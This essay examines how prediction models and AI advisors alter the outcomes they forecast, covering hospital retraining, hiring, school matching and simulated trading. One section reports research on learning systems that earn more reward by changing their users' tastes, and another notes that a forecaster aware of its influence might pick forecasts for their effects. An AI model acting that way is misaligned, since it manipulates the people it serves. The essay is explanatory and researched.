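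The hospital then retrains the score on that year's records. Only 10 percent of patients with the pattern developed sepsis, so the new score predicts 10 percent and raises no alarm. Doctors stop treating these patients early, and 300 of the next 1,000 develop sepsis instead of 100. Another retraining brings the alarm back. If the hospital instead retrains each year on all its records, starting with one year from before the score, the predicted risk falls to 20, 16.7 and then 15 percent, and the alarm stops after three years instead of one.

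Both figures are correct, since the risk is 30 percent without early treatment and 10 percent with it. The retrained score fails because it gives the risk of treated patients, and doctors use it to decide whether to treat. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success, and notes that models prompting the most effective treatment may look the least accurate afterwards.

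### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, ran simulations to measure how much damage retraining could do, using the records of 130,000 patients from hospitals in Boston and New York. They divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and pretended that doctors had used it in the next. For a chosen share of the patients who died after a correct alarm, they changed the record from death to survival, as if the alarm had saved them. Then they retrained the model on the altered records.

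The researchers reset the alarm threshold after each retraining so that the model still caught 90 percent of deaths, so any loss in performance appeared as extra false alarms. When alarms saved only 5 percent of the correctly flagged patients, one retraining cut specificity (the share of survivors who triggered no alarm) from 44 to 27 percent, which raised the number of false alarms per 1,000 survivors from 560 to 730. Performance levelled off after a few rounds of retraining.

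The fall in specificity from 44 to 27 percent is a loss of 39 percent, which is near the worst case. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version of the study put the loss after one retraining at 9 to 39 percent of the original specificity. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect patients whom the model rated safe, and that 1 percent of those who would otherwise have survived would die as a result. If a tenth of all patients die, neglect adds about as many deaths as the alarms prevent. Deaths among patients rated safe lower the threshold sharply, so neglect may explain part of the drop in specificity.

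Using one model can also spoil the data for training another. Vaid and colleagues simulated this with records from New York, in which 404 of 1,074 deaths closely followed a kidney injury. They simulated the use of a model that predicted kidney injuries, assuming that half of the injuries it caught were prevented. This removed 185 deaths from the records, and a new model trained on the altered records to predict death had a specificity of 54 percent instead of 63 percent.

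When doctors used the kidney and death models together, acting on one model's prediction could change a patient's condition and make the other's prediction out of date. This affected fewer than 1 percent of predictions when doctors acted on a tenth of correct alarms, but about 25 percent of kidney predictions and 30 percent of death predictions when they acted on three-quarters. The researchers recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment.

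The researchers also tried recording which patients' care the model had influenced, or leaving those patients out of the training data, but neither fully repaired the retrained model. A hospital still needs such records to measure the problem. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges hospitals to start tracking these patients promptly.

### Models that stay accurate while patients do worse

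A hospital that monitors its model for falling accuracy may miss the harm done by a model that stays accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

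The table uses invented survival rates and assumes equal numbers of both kinds of patient. Its last row gives the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
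| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours has halved, and the model's AUC has risen because the two groups now differ more. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this always happens when a hospital that used to treat all patients starts treating only those with good predicted outcomes, provided the treatment helps everyone. Their proof covers a single yes-or-no trait and an unchanged mix of patients, so a real hospital with dozens of measurements would have to check its own case.

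AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed rates, would have revealed a change, because the model predicted 40 percent survival and only 20 percent survived. The same paper proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after use, the hospital has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. A useful model should therefore become miscalibrated. In the sepsis example, the gap between the 30 percent predicted and the 10 percent observed is the benefit of using the model.

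Retraining can make a harmful rule permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their example, a model predicts that a stem-cell transplant patient has a 9 percent chance of survival, and the hospital denies ECMO to anyone below 10 percent. Such patients then die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0 percent. Even if ECMO improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's records will not show it, just as the wheat farmers' harvests could not show what lentils would have earned.

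Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some wards or hospitals receive the model and others do not. Comparing deaths between the two groups shows whether the model helps, even if its accuracy changes. Such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

### Evidence from working hospitals

Evidence from models in use covers parts of this loop. The loop can start only if alarms change outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two studies that suggest sepsis alerts do. In one, deaths were 18.7 percent lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. The other found that deaths fell 17 percent after a hospital introduced alerts.

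Neither study was randomised, and staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway. But if the alert caused even a third of the 18.7 percent reduction, it saved a larger share of those patients than the 5 percent in the simulation.

Other failures were not caused by people using the model. I.M. Matters reports that one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of Covid-19 because the pandemic, a structural break from outside, had changed them so much. A sepsis model from Epic, a medical records software company, reportedly identified 87 percent of high-risk patients, but only 53 percent when researchers used data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes that the model had learned doctors' suspicions. It was poor at early warning from the start,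 so its use did not cause the failure. But such a model might get worse if doctors came to rely on it and ordered fewer cultures, because it would lose one of the signs it depended on.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found that two models in live use, one for readmissions and one for suicidal behaviour, had drifted in different ways. The editorial *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* describes how they compared the number of observed and expected events. That comparison can detect drift, but a successful intervention can produce the same ratio of observed to expected events as a change in the patients.

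Scotland offers a larger and more reassuring case. Its health service has calculated a risk of emergency admission for much of the population since 2006, and family doctors can see their patients' scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a new model trained on data up to 2014. Its accuracy did not fall significantly when it was applied, unchanged, to later dates up to 2017. Either doctors' use of the scores had little effect on admissions, or the effect stayed much the same.

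This test did not cover the switch to a new score. The new model was trained on data from patients whose doctors could already see the old score. If the old score had prompted care that kept some frail patients out of hospital, the new model could have learned to rate them as fairly low-risk, and doctors using the new score might then have no reason to give that care. Liley and colleagues discuss the problem of safely updating a score already in use.

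Retraining works well when nobody has acted on the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model of emergency admissions on past records from 2018 to 2023. Regular retraining raised the average AUC from 0.875 to about 0.89. Those years included the pandemic, so the newer data mostly reflected changes that the model had not caused.

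### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

A model can predict a patient's risk both with and without treatment, instead of a single risk. For the invented sepsis patients, it would give 10 percent with treatment and 30 percent without, so a fall in cases would not be mistaken for a fall in the underlying risk. Balcarcel and colleagues favour such models but warn that the models need good data, ideally from randomised trials. If doctors treat sicker patients more often, a careless comparison of treated and untreated patients will make the treatment look harmful.

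*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests a related method, in which the model learns how outcomes depended on the predictions that people had received. The benefit depends on how developers then use the model to choose predictions. Suppose doctors treat a patient only if the model predicts sepsis. A prediction of "sepsis" is right 10 percent of the time, because treatment prevents most cases. A prediction of "no sepsis" is right 70 percent of the time, because the patient goes untreated and 30 percent fall ill. Choosing the more accurate prediction therefore leaves everyone untreated, whereas using the same model to choose the prediction that leads to fewer cases gets them treated. In the paper's simulations, changing only the rule for choosing predictions also greatly changed the outcomes.

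### People who change what the model sees

Applicants for loans or jobs often know that a model will score them and have a reason to change the information it receives, whereas patients seldom try to influence a sepsis score. Moritz Hardt and colleagues analysed this problem in 2016 as strategic classification, in which an institution chooses a rule and people then change their details if the benefit exceeds the cost.

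Suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth 100 dollars to each applicant, and each extra point costs 2 dollars to obtain through tricks that do not affect repayment. Applicants with true scores from 550 to 599 will pay to reach 600. The lender can keep them out by raising the cutoff to 650, but an applicant with a true score of 620, whom it always wanted to approve, now has to spend 60 dollars on tricks.

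The lender also has to know why scores rose. If applicants raised their scores by paying off debts, they might really have become more likely to repay, and the higher cutoff would exclude good customers. The hand-washing and wedding-ring examples under Goodhart's law differ in the same way.

Language models have made it much easier to tailor a written application. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, where employers used to favour workers who tailored their letters to the job. After language models arrived, that preference largely disappeared. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

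Those letters mostly had to persuade people. When a language model screens applications, it may matter which model wrote them. In experiments published in 2025, Jiannan Xu and colleagues found that language models tended to choose résumés they had written over human-written ones of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. This gives applicants a reason to find out which model the employer uses, although that has nothing to do with the job. If every applicant used the employer's model, the advantage would vanish and the résumés would be harder to tell apart.

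Website owners have a similar incentive when AI systems answer questions by quoting web pages. In 2024 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote pages in several ways and measured how prominently they appeared in the answers. Adding quotations, statistics and references to sources raised prominence by up to about 40 percent, while repeating keywords, an old method of ranking higher in search engines, did little. Readers may benefit when owners add better evidence. But if an AI system favors pages with statistics, owners can also gain by adding irrelevant or invented ones, and statistics become a less reliable sign of quality as more owners do this.

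### Colleagues who relied on a fixed rule

People inside an organisation may have to adapt even if the AI advisor remains accurate and nobody games it. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) distinguishes a rule, which is to do the same thing every time, from a decision, which varies with a prediction. Rules miss opportunities, but they let colleagues know what to expect.

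Suppose a canteen's chef always makes soup, because 80 percent of days are cold. A buyer orders the ingredients in advance, always for soup. The canteen earns an extra 100 dollars on days when the meal suits the weather, so always making soup brings in an average of 80 extra dollars a day. The chef then starts using a forecast that is right on 90 percent of cold days and 90 percent of warm days, and makes salad when it predicts warmth. The average rises to 90 dollars.

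But the chef now makes soup on only 74 percent of days (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). On the other 26 percent, the buyer has ordered the wrong ingredients, and replacing them costs 50 dollars, or 13 dollars a day on average. The canteen gained only 10 dollars a day from the forecast, so it is now 3 dollars a day worse off, even though the forecast is as accurate as promised.

Agrawal and colleagues call this the AI bullwhip effect. The canteen can avoid it if the chef tells the buyer each day's plan in time. If that costs 4 dollars a day, the canteen gains 6 dollars overall. It can also keep spare ingredients to reduce the cost of a mismatch, so better prediction may lead an organisation to hold larger stocks. The buyer's old habit made sense only while the chef followed a fixed rule, much as the family's spending made sense only under one policy regime.

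The paper also explains why such dependence is easy to overlook. Airports have shops and restaurants because passengers arrive early to avoid missing their flights. If an AI advisor predicted queues well enough for passengers to arrive later, the shops would lose customers, even though nobody had thought of them as part of the queueing system. The argument is theoretical, and the paper suggests testing it by comparing spending on communication and spare stock between companies that adopt AI and those that don't.

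### When AI output returns as training data

Most of these adaptations affect data that developers may use to train the next model. Hospital records lack the outcomes that a score helped to prevent, and the web contains applications, articles and answers written with language models. A model trained on such text can also learn an earlier model's mistakes as if they were facts.

In a 2024 paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a new one on text the first had produced, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation, and rare content disappeared first, an effect they called model collapse. Chance is part of the reason. A sample of documents may not mention a rare disease, and a model trained only on that sample cannot produce text about the disease for later models to learn from.

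Those experiments mostly discarded the original articles. When the researchers kept a tenth of them in each round, the decline was much smaller. Later that year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that performance in their experiments got steadily worse when each generation of models trained only on its predecessor's output, but not when each trained on the real data and all earlier output.

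A simple calculation shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose a program estimates an average from 100 real measurements with a standard deviation of 10, so its typical error is 1. It then generates 100 artificial measurements around its estimate and estimates again. If it throws away the old measurements each time, every batch adds a new error of the same size, and after 100 batches the typical error is √100, or 10. If it keeps everything, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data, and the typical error after 100 batches is only

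√(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/100²) ≈ 1.28.

Further batches would hardly increase it. Developers therefore have good reason to keep text from before language models became common, although that text describes the world as it was then. The sepsis alarm stopped after three years even though the old data were kept, because the pooled records mixed treated patients with untreated ones.

### Learners that gain by changing their users

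In all these examples, the model fits its data as well as it can, but the data have changed. In a 2020 paper, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied a different problem, in which a learning system earns more reward if it changes the people it serves. They called this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. The way developers select models can favour those that change people, even if no model plans to manipulate anyone.

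Suppose a news app shows either ordinary or sensational stories. Ordinary stories get 10 clicks a day per 100 readers. Sensational ones get 9 at first, but readers develop a taste for them, and the number grows by 0.2 each day. A program that learns only from the next click will choose ordinary stories. If the company instead runs several versions for 30 days and copies the one with the most clicks, it will choose sensational stories, which get 357 clicks per 100 readers over that period, compared with 300 for ordinary stories.

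Krueger and colleagues found this effect in simulations. They trained programs to maximise only their immediate reward, in a setting where giving up some reward now would bring more later. When they also copied the programs that had performed best over a longer period, some programs learned to give up immediate reward. More accurate data would not have prevented this, because the programs were doing what the selection process favoured.

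The researchers' remedy was to move learners regularly between environments, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. The news company could reassign readers to a different version of the app every day. If one version gave readers a taste for sensational stories, other versions would then serve those readers. This works less well if all the versions change readers in the same way, because each would then receive readers the others had already changed.

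## Which lessons carry over to AI advisors

The argument that AI advisors will repeat the failures of economic and financial models has four premises:

1. The advisor learned from how people behaved before many of them used it.
2. Once many people use it, they behave differently.
3. Their new behaviour affects something the advice depends on.
4. Neither the advisor nor its overseers foresee this or notice it in time.

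All four could hold for advice about schools. In New York City, eighth-grade students rank high school programmes, and an algorithm matches each student to one. The city tells applicants how likely each programme is to accept them, with "high" meaning at least 99 percent. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, simulated what would happen if the city recommended good nearby programmes to every student with a high chance of getting in. As more students followed the recommendations, acceptance rates fell steeply, because the original estimates didn't allow for the extra applicants. Students with the fewest good programmes nearby fared worst.

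Suppose a programme has 100 places and 90 applicants, so it accepts them all. An AI advisor then recommends it to 500 more students who are just as well qualified. If 2 percent of them apply, everyone still gets in. If 20 percent apply, 190 students compete for 100 places, and each has a 53 percent chance of getting in.

### Frequent retraining and live data

Developers can retrain an advisor often, or let it look up current information, so it need not rely on data about old behaviour. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. New York students apply once a year, so new data would arrive only after the first group had been turned down. Retraining can also introduce errors, as it did with the sepsis score that was retrained on data from patients it had already helped.

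Forecasts that allow for their own effects can be correct and still useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives examples in which forecasts match outcomes exactly but explain none of the differences between people. In an extreme case, teachers might give each pupil just enough help to make the forecast come true. A forecast of 50 percent for every pupil would then be right, but the teachers could not use it to identify who needed help most.

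Live data may also make advice more uniform. *One Size Fits None* (2026) compared the portfolios that language models recommended to different investors. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models could search the web, their recommendations varied less between investors, apparently because the search results led them to the same products. Searching barely changed how much the older GPT-4o's advice varied.

Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that machine learning is subject to the Lucas critique "except in a few cases". In his example, an airline can learn from past sales how expensive a business-class ticket has to be before he flies economy and hopes for a free upgrade, but not how that price would change under new upgrade rules.

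He allows two partial exceptions: machine learning can use data from experiments, and it can help economists estimate structural models. He was writing in 2020, before language models were widely used. A language model today can explain why new upgrade rules would change a traveller's choice, but the airline still needs data or a structural model to estimate by how much.

### Partial adoption

Many people ignore the advice they get. Chiang and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in New York, in which 16.4 percent of students who received recommendations applied to a recommended programme. In the comparison group, 10.5 percent applied to a programme the researchers would have recommended to them, so the recommendations changed the applications of about 6 students in 100.

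This objection defeats the premise for practical purposes if the followers are few compared with the places available. But in markets, a small share of users can have a disproportionate effect. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisors that manage clients' shares. When the advisors managed 1 percent of the market, their own trading caused a five-day market fall of more than 0.62 percent only 1 percent of the time. That threshold rose to 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent of the market and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. Fifteen times as much money produced only three and a half times the fall, so early growth in adoption added the most risk. This pattern depends largely on Kohli's assumption that prices move with the square root of the amount traded.

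Advice can also affect people indirectly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became much more common in speech after its release, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Future models may learn from that speech.

An AI advisor can change people without making them more alike. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed dilemmas with a language model and then wrote their own advice. They reused words and ideas from their conversations, but their advice did not converge, because the influence differed between conversations. So when only some people follow an advisor, the premise holds less strongly in some settings and fails in others, depending on what is scarce and whether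 followers act alike.

### Effects too small to matter

Much advice does not depend on what other people do. Instructions for unblocking a sink still work if a million people follow them. The argument that models fail because people use them does not apply to such advice, however popular the advisor becomes.

Widely used advice fails more often when it concerns prices, scarce places or the chance of success. Chiang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Altmann and others on online job-search advice, in which the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers studied the number of people advised as part of the experiment.

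The evidence from share trading is weaker. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a strategy based on language models' readings of the news. Its five-year Sharpe ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after such models became widely available in about 2018. The strategy's inventors attribute the decline to crowding, but other changes in the market could also have reduced its profits.

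Measuring only average effects can miss large ones in a crisis. In Kohli's simulations, the market's yearly volatility was 19.5 percent without AI advisors and 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market. Yet when Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with advisors managing 10 percent of the market, the market fell about 48 percent instead of 39.7 percent.

### Can an advisor allow for its own influence?

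A language model can at least discuss what would happen if people believed its advice, which an economic model from the 1970s could not do. Its provider can also count how many users receive the same answer. If the model and its provider used these abilities well, the premise that nobody foresees the change would no longer hold.

There seems to be no published test of whether current language models change their advice because many other people will follow it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that existing evaluations "do not yet establish reflexive effects", meaning effects of forecasts on the outcomes they predict.

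*Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) is probably the closest test. Park asked OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to predict monthly movements in share prices during two past booms and crashes. Some prompts explained the investor George Soros's theory that prices and companies' fortunes influence each other. Explaining the full theory raised GPT-5's accuracy from 52.8 to 59.0 percent when the model had five years of price history, but lowered its accuracy from 54.9 to 50.7 percent when it had three. Each figure covers 144 months and has a standard error of about 4 points, so these changes are hard to distinguish from luck. The models were also forecasting past prices, which they could not influence. Park leaves to future research the case in which the forecaster takes part in the market.

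In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested a situation closer to a crowded road, in which groups of three or four language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. By comparison, three agents each choosing at random to use a one-place resource a third of the time would overload it in 26 percent of rounds.

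That comparison is harsh because the agents earned a point not only for using the resource when there was room, but also for staying away when it was overloaded. With three agents and room for one, if each used the resource half the time, none could earn more by changing its own behaviour, and the resource would be overloaded in half of the rounds. The smaller models' results were therefore close to what selfish play would produce, while the larger models did worse. Mori and Johnson did not tell the agents that the others were language models, and the runs with larger and smaller models differed in other ways too.

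Models sometimes respond to information about the other participants. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models playing a game with a shared fund changed their contributions in five or six of nine prompt combinations when told they were playing against themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. However, cooperating in a game is a different task from deciding how often to recommend a beach.

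A simple, direct test would be to ask many copies of a model for a quiet beach, telling each copy that 300 people are asking and that the best beach has room for 150 more. If everyone follows the advice, the model should name that beach about half the time. The copies could do this without communicating, by choosing at random.

Sometimes an advisor can avoid predicting people's reactions by giving a separate forecast for each one, like a sepsis score that gives the risk with and without treatment. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of Covid-19. Suppose a government imposes restrictions only if it expects a wave of infections, and the restrictions prevent the wave. No single forecast will then be right, but "a wave without restrictions, no wave with them" is correct whatever the government does. This works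 only if the forecast affects infections solely through the government's decision. If people stay at home after reading it, their reaction can make it wrong.

An advisor that understands its influence could also exploit it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a model trained only on past events, which it could not affect, might start choosing forecasts for their effects once it knows it can influence outcomes.

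A provider's usage records show how many people received an answer, but usually not how many acted on it or what rival advisors recommended. According to figures Kohli cites, one provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, so that company could detect many crowds on its own. But the ability to reason and to count users does no more than limit the premise until providers use it to change the advice.

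### How AI advisors differ from economic models

Like the reduced-form models Lucas criticised, AI advisors learn patterns that may no longer hold once people have their advice. But models that predicted loan defaults mainly affected lending. A single language model can advise people about schools, medicine and shares, so an error or a misleading source could affect many kinds of decision at once.

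*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) showed that agreement among language models can help or harm a market, depending on the quality of the information they share. In a simulated market, replacing traders who bought and sold at random with language models brought prices closer to the asset's true value. But when every model also received misleading commentary claiming that the value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high, a market made up entirely of language models had prices that were on average five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders.

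AI advisors may also act faster. Kohli compared advisors that checked portfolios every day and traded immediately with automated advisors that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month. Extreme market falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the faster advisors.

One provider's error is more dangerous when there are few providers. When Kohli fed misleading information to a provider serving 80 percent of the simulated advisors, share prices fell by 1.05 percent. The same error at one of ten equally large providers lowered them by 0.19 percent.

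Developers also lack records of a period when most people relied on AI advice. Fernández-Villaverde complained that economists had only 292 quarters of reliable American data, from 1947 to 2019. But those quarters at least included several monetary policies.

In other ways AI advisors are easier to manage. A provider can give its model a daily count of how many people received a given recommendation the day before. Developers can also run thousands of copies of the model before release, which economists could never do with households. They still have to estimate how human users will respond. Xu found that training on simulated policies can help, but the training data included the policies used in the test.

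A single provider can also coordinate its advice. Chiang and colleagues used past applications to simulate how many recommendations each school programme could absorb, then capped the number accordingly. They knew how the matching algorithm worked, so the main uncertainty was how students would respond. Suppose the advisor in the invented example wants at least 80 percent of applicants to get in. The programme can then have at most 125 applicants, 35 more than usual. If 20 percent of students follow the advice, the advisor can recommend the programme to 175 students.

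In the New York trial, no student who received recommendations was rejected by a recommended programme, although more than half of those programmes had more applicants than places the year before. This is encouraging, but only 444 students received recommendations, too few to show whether the caps would prevent crowding across the whole city.

### Comparison groups and staged adoption

The best way to measure an advisor's effect is to withhold the advisor from some people chosen at random, though those people miss any benefit. In New York, about 25 students, or 5.6 percent of those who received recommendations, were matched to a recommended programme, compared with about 27, or 3.3 percent, of the 822 students in the comparison group. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, and a reliable test of it would need roughly 1,250 students in each group.

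A randomised trial can overstate the benefit of advice when people who receive it compete with people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people in a town are looking for 400 jobs, and half of them receive advice. If 230 of the advised group and 170 of the others find work, the advice seems to raise the chance of a job by 12 percentage points. But employers would have filled the 400 jobs anyway, and if everyone received the advice, the advantage would disappear. Researchers can detect this by advising different shares of people in different towns.

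Staged adoption has a similar weakness. A provider can release an advisor to a few users, check the results and then expand. But in the school example, if 2 percent of students follow the advice in the first stage, it causes no rejections and so gives no warning of what happens at 20 percent. Fernández-Villaverde makes the same point about a shop that moves its soft drinks closer to the checkout. The test shows how that shop's sales change, but not what would happen to national prices and diets if every shop had to move its drinks. Like Leeper and Zha's modest interventions, these changes are easy to predict because they are small, but their size also limits what people can learn from them.

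Providers could instead release the advisor to everyone in one town before moving to the next. That would reveal local crowding, though not effects on a national market. A provider that wanted to see a full admissions cycle at 5, 20 and 50 percent adoption would also have to wait three years before a general release, and by then it might have replaced the model.

### Published rules of advice

Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of policy only if people knew the policy rule. By the same reasoning, a provider could publish how its advisor decides what to recommend. For example, the provider might promise that the advisor will recommend a school programme to no more than 175 students, so that families could judge how much competition to expect.

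*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) points out that if every driver receives the same route and it becomes congested, drivers may learn to ignore the advice. A known rule for spreading drivers across routes might prevent that and help preserve trust, although those sent the slow way could still object.

The case for published rules rests mostly on Lucas's argument, since no one seems to have tested them with AI advisors. Published rules also make manipulation easier. If traders know that an advisor sells shares after a client loses 15 percent, they can sell first and buy the shares back more cheaply.

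Language models may not follow a published rule consistently. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that repeating a question could produce different recommendations, mainly because the model wrote new advice each time. A provider could use a separate program to enforce a few firm limits, such as the cap on school recommendations.

### Varied models and limits on speed

Using several models protects people best against errors that only one provider makes, and less when the models behave alike. In *AI Financial Advice*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra showed very similar patterns in the financial advice they gave. Ross and colleagues tested seven models in 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models, while coming from the same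 provider made no clear difference. People who want models that behave differently might therefore have to accept weaker ones.

Kohli's simulations suggest that varying the trading rules helps more than varying the models. The table shows how several changes affect extreme market falls when AI advisors manage 5 percent of the market.

| Change | Effect on extreme falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | about 0% |
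| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Capping the advisors' combined trading when it is heavy | −35% |
| Varying the rules that trigger sales | −52% |
| Spread trades, capped trading and varied rules together | −63% |

Changing providers did little because the models' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The market as a whole fell when risk rules required many advisors to reduce their clients' shareholdings at the same time. Using different models did reduce the damage from one provider's error, as the earlier example showed. Adding random noise to each advisor's opinions did harm. At the highest setting, it increased trading about elevenfold, cost clients the equivalent of 2.26 percent a year and made extreme falls larger.

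In the simulations, spreading trades over five days benefited clients because it reduced the effect of their own trades on prices, although a client who wants to leave a falling market has to wait. The strictest cap applied on 54 percent of days, which would interfere with ordinary trading. When Kohli combined a looser cap with the other two measures, the looser cap applied on only 0.7 percent of days and clients were no worse off on average. In the replay of 2020, the combination cut the additional fall from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

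These results come from one researcher's simulations. The advisors followed fixed rules instead of using language models, and no other traders could anticipate their sales or step in to buy. Kohli's assumption about how similar the models are also came from Ross and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence that varied models offer little protection.

A trading halt is a blunter limit. American exchanges stop trading market-wide after a 7 percent fall. This gives buyers time to arrive but, as Kohli notes, it comes late. People who fear being unable to sell may also rush to do so before the halt. Kohli's simulated advisors could not sell early in this way, so the results don't show how well halts would work with advisors that expected them.

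### Reserves and stress tests

A reserve leaves room for an advisor to be wrong. A bank with spare equity can avoid selling assets when measured risk rises, and a school programme can leave some places unfilled. An advisor can leave similar room by making fewer recommendations.

In the school example, recommending the programme to 175 students keeps the chance of a place at 80 percent if 20 percent follow the advice. If 40 percent follow it, 160 students apply and the chance drops to about 63 percent. If the advisor recommends the programme to only 50 students, the chance stays above 90 percent even if 40 percent follow the advice. But the other 125 students never hear of a programme that would probably have accepted them. Experience with banks supports keeping reserves, but it does not show how large they should be for a school or an AI provider.

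To choose a size, a provider or regulator needs a stress test that includes everyone's reaction. An ordinary test might check whether one bank could survive a 10 percent fall in prices. A fuller test would also account for the rounds of selling by banks and AI advisors that the fall could set off.

In Kohli's replays, an early example, AI advisors managing 10 percent of the market deepened the 1998 fall by 2.5 percentage points and the 2020 fall by 8.6 points. But they reduced the final fall in 2008 by about 1.5 points, because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached their lowest point. A test based only on 2008 would therefore have given false reassurance about a faster crash.

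Such tests need information that companies usually keep secret. Kohli proposes that each firm encrypt its clients' trades so that a supervisor can see only the total, with a little random noise added to protect individuals. In the simulations, the noise made almost no difference when the total covered a million or more clients. The supervisor would still have to assume how people and advisors react to a fall, and repeat the test when their rules or numbers changed.
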